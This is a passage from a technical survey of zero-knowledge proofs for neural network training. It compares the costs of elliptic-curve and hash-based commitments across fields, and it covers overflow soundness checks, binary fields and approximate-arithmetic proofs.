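To reduce the work further, Ku and colleagues propose adding two points once and reusing the sum when their scalars have the same digits in several windows. They report 25 percent fewer operations and a 30 percent speedup, but their comparison covers only windows of 4 to 8 bits and full sums of at most 2¹⁶ points. With random scalars and 20-bit windows, only about 100,000 of the 1.4 × 10¹⁴ pairs in the example would have the same digits in two windows, so the method would save almost no work.

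Each addition takes several multiplications in the field of the curve's coordinates. In *ZKProphet*, Verma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) count ten for the point format that the fastest GPU libraries use. By their counts, adding points in large batches would lower this to about six, but the prover would have to store many intermediate products. At ten per addition, a commitment to 2²⁴ full-size values takes 2.5 × 10⁹ multiplications.

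### The discount for small numbers

Quantized weights fit in 8 or 16 bits, so nearly all of their windows are empty and the prover can skip them. For 2²⁴ weights of 8 bits, the prover needs only one window and 16.8 million additions. With 16-bit weights and a 16-bit window, it needs 16.9 million. Both cases take about one addition per weight, between a fourteenth and a fifteenth of the additions in the full-size commitment.

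The 8-bit weights save almost nothing compared with the 16-bit ones because the saving comes from skipping windows, not from using fewer bits. In shorter sums, a 16-bit window has too many buckets for the number of points, so 16-bit values need two narrower windows. The table gives the additions per value at the best window width, calculated from the formula.

| Points in one sum | 8-bit values | 16-bit values | 254-bit values |
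|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (one Hyrax row in the example) | 1.1 | 2.3 | 36 |
| 65,536 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 25 |
| 16,777,216 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 15 |

The bucket method can be slower than a simpler one when the sums are short. When Xia and colleagues added it to the openings in zkLLM, the three large openings took as long as before and the three small ones became 33 percent slower.

In the field, the weight −3 is the modulus minus 3, which is a 254-bit number. A program that converts the weights to field elements before committing therefore loses the speedup for small scalars on about half of them. To keep the speedup, it has to keep the signs separate and subtract the curve point when a weight is negative.

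Splitting values into bits, as zkDL does, can also take more additions than keeping them whole. Each 1 bit needs one addition and each 0 bit needs none, so a 32-bit value takes 16 additions if half its bits are 1. The same value would take two as a single 32-bit number in a large table.

### When the discount disappears

Small values no longer save the prover work once they are combined with a random challenge. After the verifier draws β, for example, the fraction 1/(β + value) looks like a random 254-bit number even if the value has only 8 bits. Some lookup arguments require the prover to commit to one such fraction per lookup. For the example layer, this would take between 3 × 10⁹ and 4 × 10⁹ additions, compared with about 1.5 × 10⁸ for all the committed values if they fit in 16 bits. Solberg's tree of fractions avoids these extra commitments, and an elliptic-curve prover can use it too.

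Openings have the same problem. In the multilinear version of KZG, the first quotient consists of differences between table entries, which are small, but after the first folding all the values are random. Opening a table of 2²⁴ small values therefore takes about 1.5 × 10⁸ additions, nine times as many as committing to it. With HyperKZG, the prover commits to the folded polynomials and to at least one quotient as long as the table, which takes at least 5 × 10⁸ additions in total.

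Provers limit this work by opening many tables together. In the method Chen and colleagues describe for KZG, the verifier draws a random γ, and the prover opens the sum of the polynomials weighted by powers of γ. If the tables have claims at different points, a sumcheck can first reduce them to claims at one point. For 30 tables of 2²⁴ small values, committing takes 5 × 10⁸ additions, and a single HyperKZG opening for all of them takes at least as many more.

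### Arithmetic in a wide field

The elliptic-curve prover also runs every sumcheck and lookup in the curve's scalar field, whose elements have 254 bits for BN254 and 255 for BLS12-381. A processor has to split each element into several machine words, and the work of a modular multiplication grows with the square of the number of words (Tong, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Enabling AI ASICs for Zero Knowledge Proof*). Multiplying two D-word numbers takes about D² word multiplications, and reducing the product modulo the prime takes about D² more.

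For four 64-bit words, this predicts 32 word multiplications. Carolino, Nussbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU*, use exactly 32 multiply-adds, plus 16 additions and an overflow check. GPUs have 32-bit integer units, so each element takes up eight words and the same multiplication needs about 128 word multiplications. An element of a 31-bit field fits in one word, so multiplying two elements needs about two word multiplications.

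The difference in practice is smaller than 64-fold. A small-field prover does much of its work in an extension field, where one degree-4 multiplication takes 16 multiplications in the small field, or about 32 word multiplications. Memory bandwidth also narrows the gap. When Xia and colleagues multiplied long lists of field elements on an A100 GPU, the 31-bit multiplications ran at the full measured memory bandwidth and the 254-bit ones at 88 percent of it. A 254-bit element takes 32 bytes instead of 4, so the 254-bit multiplications were about nine times slower. In the same measurements, the rate of integer instructions limited sumcheck, so the extra arithmetic matters more there.

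For the example layer, committing to 1.5 × 10⁸ small values takes about 1.5 × 10⁹ wide multiplications. Folding the matrices and building the lookup trees take another 6 × 10⁸, and running sumchecks on the trees adds more. With small values, the commitments and the rest of the proof therefore require similar amounts of arithmetic, so speeding up the MSM alone would not reduce much of the proving time.

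Wide field elements also take up a lot of memory. Lim and Yong calculate that 70 billion weights occupy 2.24 TB as field elements, compared with 560 GB as 8-byte integers. They kept the integers on disk and committed to them in batches, but this stage still used up to 387 GB of memory.

The choice of curve also affects how much computation the prover does. BN254 is fast, but improved attacks have reduced its estimated security to about 100 bits. A developer who needs close to 128 bits can use BLS12-381, whose points have 381-bit coordinates. Each coordinate takes six 64-bit words, so each multiplication in a point addition needs about 72 word multiplications, instead of the 32 needed for BN254.

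### Generating the reference string

KZG requires one-time setup that can take longer than generating a proof. Liang and colleagues measured both for a transformer with 32 million parameters, using one thread of an Intel Xeon server processor. Generating the reference string took 692 seconds. Registering one block, which includes committing to its weights, took 64 seconds, and proving a forward pass of that block for 8 tokens took 41 seconds. The string occupied 126 MB, and a verifier took 277 seconds to load and validate it the first time.

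The developer can reuse the string for every later proof, so the 692 seconds come to 0.07 seconds per step over 10,000 gradient steps. But the string grows with the largest table. The largest weight matrices in this model have 2²⁰ entries. A string for tables of 2²⁴ entries would take about three hours on the same thread and occupy 1.6 GB. Splitting a large table into pieces and committing to each one avoids the longer string.

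The harder requirement is that nobody knows τ. Liang and colleagues generated their string inside the test program, as did Lim and Yong. This is fine for timing but not secure, because whoever runs the program could keep τ and forge proofs. Real deployments use a ceremony in which many parties each contribute randomness, and Chen and colleagues note that one honest participant is enough to keep τ secret. Each state in a treaty could take part and would then have to trust only itself. Hyrax does not need a ceremony.

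### Speed on processors and GPUs

*BigDipper* (2023) reports that a KZG commitment to 1 MiB of data on BN254 takes about 100 milliseconds using 12 threads of an Apple M4 Pro. At 32 bytes per scalar, this is about 330,000 full-size scalars per second, and 2²⁴ of them would take 51 seconds. Liang and colleagues registered a block of 3.1 million weights at about 50,000 weights per second on one thread.

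GPUs are much faster than CPUs, especially for long sums. Verma and colleagues compared the fastest GPU libraries on an NVIDIA A40 with arkworks, a widely used software library, on a server with two 64-core processors. The GPU was 34 times faster for 2¹⁵ points, 176 times for 2²⁰, 693 times for 2²⁴ and 800 times for 2²⁶. A prover with many short sums, such as those for Hyrax rows, benefits less from a GPU unless it computes them in large batches.

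The instruction rate gives a rough lower limit on the time for one commitment. Xia and colleagues measured 9.7 × 10¹² integer instructions per second on one pipeline of an A100. Committing to 2²⁴ full-size scalars requires 2.5 × 10⁹ wide multiplications, or about 3 × 10¹¹ word multiplications, which would take 0.03 seconds at that rate. Real programs take longer because the GPU often has to wait for data or for the previous step of a long multiplication. Carolino and colleagues found that, for this reason, a well-configured CPU could outperform their own GPU program.

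AI accelerators can also compute MSMs. Tong and colleagues rewrote the wide multiplications as 8-bit matrix products, which suit Google's TPUs. Eight TPU v6e chips reached up to 1.2 times the MSM throughput of an earlier GPU system on an NVIDIA V100, a chip from 2017.

### Advantages of the elliptic-curve design

A wide field makes exact arithmetic simple. In the fixed-point model of Liang and colleagues, no sum of products exceeded 46 bits, so none could wrap around in a 255-bit field. In a 31-bit field, the same sums would wrap, and the prover would have to split them or use smaller numbers. Random challenges can also come directly from the wide field. For the example product, the chance of successful cheating in the sumcheck was at most 47 divided by the field size, which is below 2⁻²⁴⁷.

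The proofs are short too. Liang and colleagues' proof for one block is about 19 kB, although their verifier also reads 2 MB of intermediate values that the proof does not hide.

Finally, the sum of the commitments to two tables is the commitment to the sum of the tables, because f(τ)·G + g(τ)·G = (f + g)(τ)·G. This additivity also holds for Pedersen commitments with the same fixed points, and opening many tables at once relies on it. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) uses it to show that the model inside a proof matches a commitment that the developer published earlier. Other systems recompute the published commitment inside the proof, which for some models takes more than 90 percent of the prover's time. For the image classifier VGG, *Artemis* reduced the overhead of this check from a factor of 11.5 to 1.1. It works with any additive polynomial commitment, including those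 without a trusted setup. In training, the prover can also add the commitments to the old weights and to the change to get a commitment to the updated weights.

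## Choosing a small field and keeping the arithmetic exact

A hash-based prover can use whichever field makes its arithmetic fastest. According to Skatharoudis's *The Small-Field Turn in Succinct Proofs* (2026), a small field speeds up arithmetic, but the prover has to restore security with larger random challenges and simulate operations that no longer fit in the field. In a neural network, the operations that may not fit are long sums of products. These fit easily in a 254-bit field but barely fit in a 31-bit field, even for 8-bit numbers.

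| Field | Modulus p | Largest power of two dividing p − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBear | 2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1 | 2²⁷ |
| KoalaBear | 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1 | 2²⁴ |
| Mersenne31 | 2³¹ − 1 | 2 |
| MamaBear | 2⁴⁹ − 2³⁴ + 1 | 2³⁴ |
| Goldilocks | 2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1 | 2³² |

### The cost of one multiplication

A processor multiplies two field elements as integers and then reduces the product modulo p. The special form of these primes simplifies the reduction. Modulo Mersenne31, 2³¹ equals 1, so a product a·2³¹ + b reduces to a + b. The programming school RareSkills counts two additions for this step. Modulo Goldilocks, 2⁶⁴ equals 2³² − 1, so a few additions and subtractions are enough. BabyBear and KoalaBear provers usually reduce with extra multiplications. *Circle STARKs* (Haböck, Levit and Papini, 2024) reports that Mersenne31 multiplications were about 40 percent faster than BabyBear ones on an Intel laptop processor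 with vector instructions.

After the first random challenge, the prover mostly handles extension-field elements. In the degree-4 extension of KoalaBear, an element is a polynomial a₀ + a₁Y + a₂Y² + a₃Y³ with KoalaBear coefficients, and Y⁴ equals 3. The constant coefficient of a product is

a₀b₀ + 3(a₁b₃ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₁)

and the other three are similar, so one multiplication takes 16 small products. Solberg adds up the four products for each coefficient before reducing, which works because each is below p² and 4p² is still below 2⁶⁴. This raised the GPU's throughput from 255 billion extension multiplications per second to the 371 billion given earlier, although an instruction count had predicted no gain. The same method fails in a degree-8 extension, where the sum of eight products no longer fits in 64 bits.

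CPU timings depend on the software as much as on the field. *Binary Tower Efficiency*, an undated slide deck from Ulvetanna, the developer of the binary-field prover Binius, lists 3.5 nanoseconds for a multiplication in the degree-2 extension of Goldilocks, 55 in the degree-4 extension of BabyBear and 59 in the 254-bit field of BN254. At 55 nanoseconds, each of the 16 BabyBear products in an extension multiplication takes about 3.4 nanoseconds, nearly as long as a full Goldilocks extension multiplication. The BabyBear code was therefore probably poorly optimized, and its timing is weak evidence of the field's speed.

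On a GPU, Verma and colleagues measured a latency of about 2,650 cycles for a wide multiplication, against at most 244 for an addition.

Small fields save less time on short tables because starting each GPU program takes a fixed time. In *zkDuel*, Narang, Daftardar and Reagen (2026) ran sumcheck on an NVIDIA H100 using code written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPUs. With tables of 2²⁰ 32-bit entries, the GPU was idle 91 percent of the time. With 2²⁴ entries of 256 bits, it was idle 10 percent of the time. The 32-bit runs also left out extension-field arithmetic, so their times are a best case for the small field.

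*MamaBearZKP* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a 49-bit prime to suit AVX-512IFMA, a set of processor instructions that multiply 52-bit integers. The spare bits let the program postpone modular reductions. On one thread, the prover was up to 18 times faster than Plonky3, a widely used library that Zhang and colleagues ran with BabyBear and AVX-512 instructions. It was up to 21 times faster than a Goldilocks baseline, and up to 45 times faster on eight threads. The field explains only part of these speedups, because Zhang and colleagues also redesigned the proving software around it and used a different protocol from Plonky3's. The results therefore don't provide the controlled comparison across fields whose absence Skatharoudis calls the area's "sharpest empirical gap".

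### Fast transforms and the circle construction

Most hash-based commitments treat the data as the coefficients of a polynomial f and evaluate it at 2ᵏ points. A fast Fourier transform does this in about k·2ᵏ steps instead of 2²ᵏ. It separates the even and odd coefficients, so that f(x) = e(x²) + x·o(x²), and x and −x share the same values of e and o. Squaring the points halves their number, and the transform repeats the step on the smaller set. This requires the points to form a group whose size, 2ᵏ, divides p − 1.

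KoalaBear's largest such group has 2²⁴ points. Solberg's code doubles the length of the data, so one column can hold at most 2²³ values. The example layer's 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 2²⁴ values, so it needs at least two columns.

For Mersenne31, p − 1 is divisible by 2 only once, which leaves just the points 1 and −1. But p + 1 is exactly 2³¹, and Haböck and colleagues use a group of that size, the pairs (x, y) with x² + y² = 1. The number 7 is also a prime one below a power of two, and modulo 7 there are eight such pairs: (±1, 0), (0, ±1) and (±2, ±2). The group operation is rotation, which combines two pairs into

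(x₀x₁ − y₀y₁, x₀y₁ + y₀x₁)

Combining a pair with itself changes x to 2x² − 1. Repeating this from (2, 2) gives (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Each step maps two points to one, so the map can replace squaring in the transform.

Starknet's documentation describes another solution, the degree-2 extension of Mersenne31, which has (p − 1)(p + 1) nonzero elements. Evaluations at points in the extension generally take two words each, whereas evaluations on the circle stay in the small field. On one thread, the circle transform was 1.4 times as fast as the BabyBear transform for sizes from 2¹⁶ to 2²². On eight threads, the two took the same time because memory bandwidth limited both.

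### How large the extension field must be

In a 31-bit field, a cheating prover could pass the sumcheck for the example product with probability up to about 2⁻²⁵, so the challenges must come from an extension field. Lookups and commitments need a larger extension than this sumcheck does.

In Solberg's system, a false lookup passes with probability about 2³¹ divided by the field size, or 2⁻⁹³ in the degree-4 extension of KoalaBear. The prover must also solve a small hashing puzzle before it can compute the lookup challenges. This multiplies the work of each attempt to cheat by 2¹¹, which brings the security to about 104 bits. Each lookup combines several numbers, such as an input and an output, using random weights before comparing them. Solberg draws a separate weight for each number. Using powers of one random number instead would lose 2.6 bits of security.

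The verifier must also check that the committed data is close to a valid codeword. For codewords of 2²⁴ symbols, the proven error bound that Solberg uses is about 2⁸⁴ divided by the field size. A degree-4 extension would guarantee only 40 bits of security under this bound, so Solberg uses a degree-8 extension of about 248 bits for the commitment, which gives 164 bits.

Applying the same two bounds to the other fields gives the following minimum degrees. The lookup columns include the 11-bit puzzle.

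| Base field | Lookups, 100 bits | Lookups, 128 bits | Commitment, 100 bits | Commitment, 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyBear, KoalaBear or Mersenne31 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| MamaBear | 3 | 3 (127 bits) | 4 | 5 |
| Goldilocks | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A designer can choose a smaller extension by relying on unproved conjectures about the code. But Fenzi and Sanso (2025) studied codes that start in a small field and are extended to a larger one, and found strong attacks that affect the parameter ranges hash-based proofs use in practice. The blockchain network Linea uses a degree-4 extension of a 31-bit field and plans to move to degree 6.

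### Sums that exceed the modulus

Field arithmetic agrees with signed integer arithmetic only while results stay between −p/2 and p/2, where p is the field's modulus. If 8-bit numbers run from −127 to 127, each product is at most 16,129 in absolute value. A sum of 2¹⁵ products can reach 5.3 × 10⁸, which is below half of KoalaBear's modulus, 1.07 × 10⁹. The table shows how many products fit in the worst case.

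| Field | 8-bit by 8-bit products | 16-bit by 16-bit products |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBear | 62,411 | 0 |
| KoalaBear | 66,052 | 0 |
| Mersenne31 | 66,572 | 1 |
| MamaBear | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10⁵ |
| Goldilocks | 5.7 × 10¹⁴ | 8.6 × 10⁹ |

In the example layer, each entry of Y and dX is a sum of 4,096 products. If the numbers have 8 bits, that sum fits in any of these fields. Each entry of the weight gradient dW is a sum over all tokens in the batch, so it can overflow when the others do not. For a batch of about a million tokens, a KoalaBear prover would have to split the sum into 16 blocks of 65,536 tokens. Solberg similarly splits sums in attention, where the prover adds up 4,096 positions at a time and rounds each partial sum. At that batch size, committing to 16 rounded partial sums per weight would add less than 1 percent to the layer's committed values.

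Wider numbers overflow sooner. KoalaBear can hold the sum of only 256 products of an 8-bit and a 16-bit number, and even a single product of two 16-bit numbers may overflow. a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* says that 31-bit provers have to split large values into bytes for this reason. a16z crypto develops Jolt, a competing prover that uses large prime fields, but the arithmetic is right. Splitting the entries of both matrices into two bytes each turns one matrix product into four and adds range checks on the bytes. MamaBear and Goldilocks avoid this, which would help if gradients need 16 bits.

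### A relation that holds only modulo p

A small result doesn't guarantee that the relation behind it is true. Suppose the prover drops 24 bits from a sum s to obtain an 8-bit value c. It proves that the remainder

s + 2²³ − 2²⁴·c

lies between 0 and 2²⁴ − 1, and that c lies between −127 and 127. If s = 0, the correct result is c = 0. But KoalaBear's modulus is 127 × 2²⁴ + 1, so 2²⁴ × 127 equals −1 modulo p. For c = 127 the remainder is then 2²³ + 1, which is in the allowed range. Both checks pass, and the prover has turned a zero into the largest 8-bit value. Over the integers, the remainder would have been about −2.1 billion.

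Solberg prevents this by limiting the shift to 22 bits. With sums below 2²⁹, the integer remainder then lies between about −1.1 billion and 1.1 billion. To pass the check, a false remainder would have to differ from an allowed one by at least p, about 2.1 billion, and no integer in this range does.

Normalization has a similar problem. The prover has to write the sum of squares as a power of two times a 16-bit number to look up an inverse square root. For a sum of 130,050, the correct 16-bit number is 32,512, with a right shift of two bits. But 130,050 × 2¹⁴ is p + 32,767, which equals 32,767 modulo p, so the prover could claim a left shift of 14 bits and the number 32,767. A vector of length 361 would then pass as one of length 1.4. Solberg's prover therefore looks up the sum itself whenever it claims a left shift, and the lookup accepts only sums below 2¹⁶.

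Solberg proves for every operation that, if its range checks hold, the relation is true modulo p exactly when it is true over the integers. The necessary bounds are easy to miss. During development, a randomized search found false results that one rounding check would have accepted, and Solberg added another lookup to exclude them. Each new operation in a backward pass or an optimizer would need the same audit.

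Each range check takes one lookup whatever its width, because a single table of 2²⁶ rows contains all the ranges up to 24 bits. An elliptic-curve prover also needs range checks on its quotients, but it has far fewer bounds to prove because its field is wide.

### Splitting the lookups

The lookup argument compares two sums of fractions, one for the list and one for the table. If the list contains p copies of a value v that is not in the table, their fractions add up to p/(β + v), which is zero modulo p. In the modulo 97 example, a prover could add 97 copies of the illegal remainder 5 without changing the sum. If the whole list has fewer than p entries, no value can occur p times, so this kind of cancellation is impossible.

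In a 31-bit field, large proofs exceed that limit. The number of lookups in Solberg's proof is about 51 times KoalaBear's modulus for 4,096 tokens and more than 300 times for 16,384 tokens. The prover divides the lookups into chunks of at most 2³⁰, each with its own sum and its own count for every table entry. It commits to the chunks and the counts before the verifier draws β. Afterwards it combines the chunks with random weights, so it proves the table's side only once.

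The counts can safely exceed p because the argument uses them only modulo p. But each chunk requires a column of 2²⁶ counts. A proof for 4,096 tokens needs at least 101 chunks, and their counts amount to about 8 percent of the proof's committed values. The example layer's gradient step has 2.5 × 10⁸ lookups, so one chunk could hold the lookups of four such layers. The moduli of MamaBear and Goldilocks are large enough for all the lookups to go in one sum.

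### Binary fields

Elements of a binary field are represented as strings of bits. Addition is XOR, with no carries, and multiplication treats the bits as coefficients of a polynomial. The field with four elements consists of 0, 1, X and X + 1, where X² = X + 1. If the 2-bit number 3 stands for X + 1, then 3 + 1 = 2 and 3 × 3 = X² + 1 = X, which is also 2.

Binius uses a tower of such fields, in which each level doubles the number of bits per element, up to 128. *Frontiers and Open Problems* explains that an element of a smaller field is also an element of every larger one. The prover can therefore store a bit as one bit and still draw challenges from a large field. Prime-field provers waste space by storing single bits in full field elements. Ulvetanna notes that 2,328 of the 2,531 columns in a Goldilocks circuit for the hash function Keccak contained only single bits, each stored in a 64-bit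 element.

Ulvetanna measured how the time to commit to 2²⁸ values depends on their width, using one thread of an Intel laptop processor. Hyrax is the elliptic-curve commitment described earlier. The Goldilocks prover is Plonky2, a predecessor of Plonky3.

| Width of the values | Hyrax on BN254 | Goldilocks with Keccak | Binius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 85 s | 29 s | 0.6 s |
| 8 bits | 119 s | 29 s | 5.2 s |
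| 32 bits | 287 s | 29 s | 29 s |
| 64 bits | 606 s | 29 s | 59 s |

Binius has a large advantage for bits, a useful one for 8-bit weights and none from 32 bits upward. Its developers later introduced ring switching, which packs small elements into large ones before committing, for example 128 bits into one 128-bit element. Every 128-bit element corresponds to a valid string of 128 bits, so the prover can use a commitment designed for the large field without separately proving that each entry is a bit. Another protocol converts a claim about the bits into one about the packed elements.

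Binary-field multiplication is also efficient in hardware. On an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, Ulvetanna's multiplier for a 32-bit binary field used 4,894 logic gates, compared with 12,306 for Mersenne31, and had about half the delay. But binary-field multiplication does not give the integer product, whereas Mersenne31 multiplication does as long as the result is small.

The reduction of a matrix product to two vectors works in any field, but in a binary field it proves a product computed with XOR and polynomial multiplication. To prove the integer product that a neural network uses, the prover has to build each multiplication out of bit operations. A simple 8-bit multiplier needs 64 ANDs for the partial products and about 56 for the carries, and adding the result to a 29-bit sum takes about 30 more. At roughly 150 ANDs per multiply-add, the example layer's gradient step needs about 1.5 ×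 10¹³ ANDs, compared with 6.7 × 10⁷ folding multiplications in a prime field.

A prover can also put integers into exponents. For a fixed element g, raising gˣ to the power w gives g^(xw), and multiplying such results adds their exponents, so the final exponent of g is the dot product. This avoids the carries, but the prover still has to process every multiplication. Lookups also need a different method, because 1 + 1 = 0 in a binary field, so two copies of an illegal value cancel in a sum of fractions.

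No published benchmark measures how much computation it takes to prove an integer matrix product in a binary field. Ulvetanna's benchmarks cover commitments, hashes, transforms and single multiplications. On this evidence, binary fields suit the parts of a training proof that consist of bit operations, such as showing that the training data matches a published SHA-256 hash. A prime-field proof could cover the matrix products, but the prover would also have to show that both proofs refer to the same data.

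### Floating-point training and approximate proofs

With these checks, the proof covers an exact integer computation, while the original model ran in floating point. Solberg measured the difference for inference. On the text collection WikiText-2, the integer version of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B predicted the same next token as the 16-bit floating-point version at 86.3 percent of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 8.3 percent higher, and about a third of that gap came from using only 8 bits for attention queries and keys. The integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the floating-point versions on MMLU and GSM8K. Solberg also cites FlashProve, an Anthropic system that uses the Goldilocks field. FlashProve's integer model chose a different token at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions on two sets of text. The two systems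 use different models and number formats, so these figures do not show that a larger field gives better accuracy.

The differences can build up during training because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A developer can avoid a mismatch by training in the same integer arithmetic the proof covers, as long as the model still learns well. Proving the floating-point run itself would mean reproducing every rounding in the order the hardware performed it.

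A third option is to prove that a result is close to the exact one. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes interactive proofs in which both parties compute with finite precision. An honest prover always succeeds if the claimed output is within a small distance Δ₀ of the true value, and a cheating prover almost always fails if the output is off by more than a larger distance Δ. Earlier proof systems could handle floating-point operations or error tolerances, but their own arithmetic was still exact.

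Das and colleagues build on an approximate sumcheck that Bitan and colleagues presented at EUROCRYPT 2026. The verifier can check for exact equality in a finite field, but with real numbers it has to tolerate small differences, and a prover can exploit this by shrinking its error in every round. If a claimed sum is wrong by δ, the prover can add δ(1 − 2t)²/2 to the true polynomial g(t), which raises g(0) + g(1) by exactly δ. If the verifier then draws t at random between 0 and 1, the remaining error is at most δ/2 and typically about 7 percent of δ. Over the 12 rounds of the example product, an error of 0.1 would typically shrink to about 10⁻¹⁵, close to the precision of 64-bit floating point.

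Bitan and colleagues bound how fast the error can shrink, using results on how often a polynomial takes small values. Das and colleagues extend the method from single sums to layered circuits. They draw all challenges from complex numbers of absolute value 1, where their error bounds hold, and set the tolerance for each layer by working backward from the input. Their proofs hold even against provers with unlimited computing power, so a quantum computer would not break them.

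This does not yet give a practical proof of training. The circuits contain only additions and multiplications, so ReLU and softmax would need polynomial approximations or separate proofs. The zero-knowledge version requires communication nearly proportional to the length of the secret data, which in training includes the weights. The number of bits of precision that Das and colleagues prove sufficient grows roughly in proportion to circuit depth, which increases with each gradient step.

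## Pricing hash-based commitments at a fixed security level

A hash-based commitment takes the same work per value regardless of the value's size, whereas an elliptic-curve commitment takes less work for small weights. Raising the security level mainly requires the prover to reveal more of the encoded table, which makes the proof larger but barely slows the prover.

Skatharoudis (2026) sorts these commitments into two families in *SoK*. One, which includes FRI and WHIR, is built on Reed–Solomon codes, and the other, which includes Ligero and Brakedown, arranges the table as a matrix and encodes its rows with a linear code.

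### Encoding the table

A Reed–Solomon code treats the table as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at more points than there are coefficients. The output table from the modulo 97 example again becomes f(X) = 8 + 7X − 11X³. The powers of 33 form a group of eight points modulo 97, namely 1, 33, 22, 47 and their negatives −1, −33, −22 and −47. At these points, in this order, f has the values

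4, 13, 16, 71, 12, 3, 0, 42

This list is the codeword. It has twice as many symbols as the table has entries, so the code's rate, ρ, is 1/2. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three points, so changing any entry of the table changes at least five of the eight symbols. A verifier can therefore detect a change by looking at a few random positions.

For a column of n values, the codeword has n/ρ symbols. A fast transform computes it in log₂(n/ρ) rounds, each with one multiplication for every two symbols. The number of multiplications per committed value is therefore

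log₂(n/ρ) / (2ρ)

The 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix used in the MSM estimate has 2²⁴ values. If the prover arranges them as 16 columns of 2²⁰ values, encoding them at rate 1/2 takes 21 small-field multiplications per value, or 3.5 × 10⁸ in total.

### Hashing the codewords

The prover then hashes the codewords into a Merkle tree. In Solberg's layout, each leaf holds four symbols from every column, so with 16 columns of 4-byte symbols, a leaf has 256 bytes. The compression function of the BLAKE3 hash processes 64 bytes per call. Each leaf therefore takes four calls, and combining the leaf hashes into a root takes about one more call per leaf. The total for 2²⁴ values is 2.6 million calls. Each call consists of about 800 additions, XORs and rotations of 32-bit words, so the prover performs about 120 of these operations per committed value.

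Encoding and hashing together take roughly 200 word operations per value. In a KZG commitment, a small value needs a single point addition, which takes about 1,280 word multiplications on a GPU. The difference in running time is smaller than the difference in operation counts because memory bandwidth often limits the encoding. On an A100, Xia and colleagues measured Reed–Solomon encoding at 74 to 76 percent of the GPU's data-copy rate.

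Solberg's GPU, an RTX PRO 6000, encoded 26 columns of 2²³ values in 6.2 milliseconds. At that rate, 2²⁴ values take about 0.5 milliseconds. In a profile of a proof for 16,384 tokens, each layer took 298 milliseconds to encode and 71 milliseconds for leaf hashing. At the same ratio, hashing would add about 0.1 milliseconds for 2²⁴ values. The prover does this work twice because the codewords are too large to keep, so it recomputes them after it learns which positions the verifier queries.

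### Opening with FRI, BaseFold or WHIR

To open many columns at once, the prover combines them into one column using random weights from the extension field. It then repeatedly folds the combined codeword in half. The folding is the same as in HyperKZG, but on the symbols of the codeword.

In the example, the symbols at 1 and −1 are 4 and 12. Half their sum is 8, and half their difference, divided by the point 1, is −4. Folding with v = 3 weights these numbers by −2 and 3, so the folded symbol is −16 − 12 = −28. HyperKZG folded the same table to 5 − 33X, which also equals −28 at X = 1. The second fold, with u = 5, leaves the constant −185, which is Z(5, 3).

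A HyperKZG verifier checks the folding at one random point using elliptic-curve operations. A hash-based prover instead commits to the folded codewords with further Merkle trees, and the verifier checks at random positions that the symbols match. These checks are called queries.

FRI shows only that the original list of symbols is close to a codeword. BaseFold uses the sumcheck challenges as the folding challenges, so the final constant is also the table's value at the point where the claim was made. WHIR folds several variables at a time and lowers the code rate each round, so later rounds need fewer queries. *An Analysis of the WHIR Interactive Oracle Proof of Proximity* (Puškin, 2026) describes WHIR as one of the most efficient known tests of this kind for the verifier.

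Opening a hash-based commitment takes little work per value. Combining the columns takes eight small multiplications per value when the weights come from a degree-8 extension. The folding work depends on the length of a column, not the number of columns, so it is negligible per value when there are thousands of columns. Solberg's GPU combined 128 columns of 2²³ values in 3.8 milliseconds, or 0.06 milliseconds per 2²⁴ values. By contrast, a multilinear KZG opening takes nine times as many point additions as the commitment when the values are small.

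### Sparse codes and the 463-second measurement

Brakedown arranges a table of N values as a square matrix, encodes each row and hashes the columns of the encoded matrix. Opening works much as in Hyrax. For the point (5, 3), the prover sends the combined row [−32, −83], and the verifier encodes it and checks the result against some columns of the encoded matrix. If the rows use a Reed–Solomon code, as in Ligero, the column for the point 1 holds 8 + 7 = 15 and 0 − 11 = −11. Combining these with the weights −4 and 5 gives −115, which matches the encoding of the combined row at the same point, −32 − 83 = −115.

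Brakedown replaces the Reed–Solomon code with a Spielman code, which needs no Fourier transform. The encoder multiplies the k values of a row by a sparse random matrix to get a shorter list of αk values. It encodes that list by the same method, then multiplies the result by another sparse matrix to get some extra symbols. The codeword consists of the original values, the encoded short list and the extra symbols. If each input to the sparse matrices affects c outputs, the encoder needs

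c · (1 + α/ρ) / (1 − α)

multiplications per value, however long the row is. With c = 10, α = 1/4 and ρ = 1/2, for example, this is 20, about the same as the 21 for the Reed–Solomon code. The advantage in theory, linear time, is therefore small for tables of practical size.

Memory access can also make sparse codes slow. *Accelerating Hash-Based Polynomial Commitment Schemes with Linear Prover Time* (Hirner, Krieger et al., 2025) reports that Orion's software, which builds on Brakedown and produces smaller proofs, took 463 seconds to commit to and open a polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients on a high-end server processor, or about 580,000 coefficients per second. The encoder accesses memory in random order, and describing its sparse matrices takes up to 1.1 GB. In Ulvetanna's benchmark, one laptop thread took 29 seconds to commit to 2²⁸ Goldilocks values with a Reed–Solomon code. That figure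 excludes the opening, and Orion's field elements have about 122 bits instead of 64, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole factor of 16.

The 463 seconds are therefore the time for one program, not for hash-based commitments in general. *Hobbit* (Pappas and Papadopoulos, 2025) combines a Spielman code with a Reed–Solomon code in a polynomial commitment that is 3.2 to 3.6 times faster than Orion's. Its prover is 2.6 times slower than Brakedown's, but its proofs are up to 8 times smaller. *Shred-to-Shine Metamorphosis of (Distributed) Polynomial Commitments* presents a Reed–Solomon scheme that proves 3.5 times faster than Orion and 10 times faster than DeepFold, another Reed–Solomon scheme. The field and the software also affect proving time. On one thread, the MamaBear prover from Zhang and colleagues makes DeepFold commitments up to 15 times faster than their Goldilocks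 baseline.

### How many queries the verifier needs

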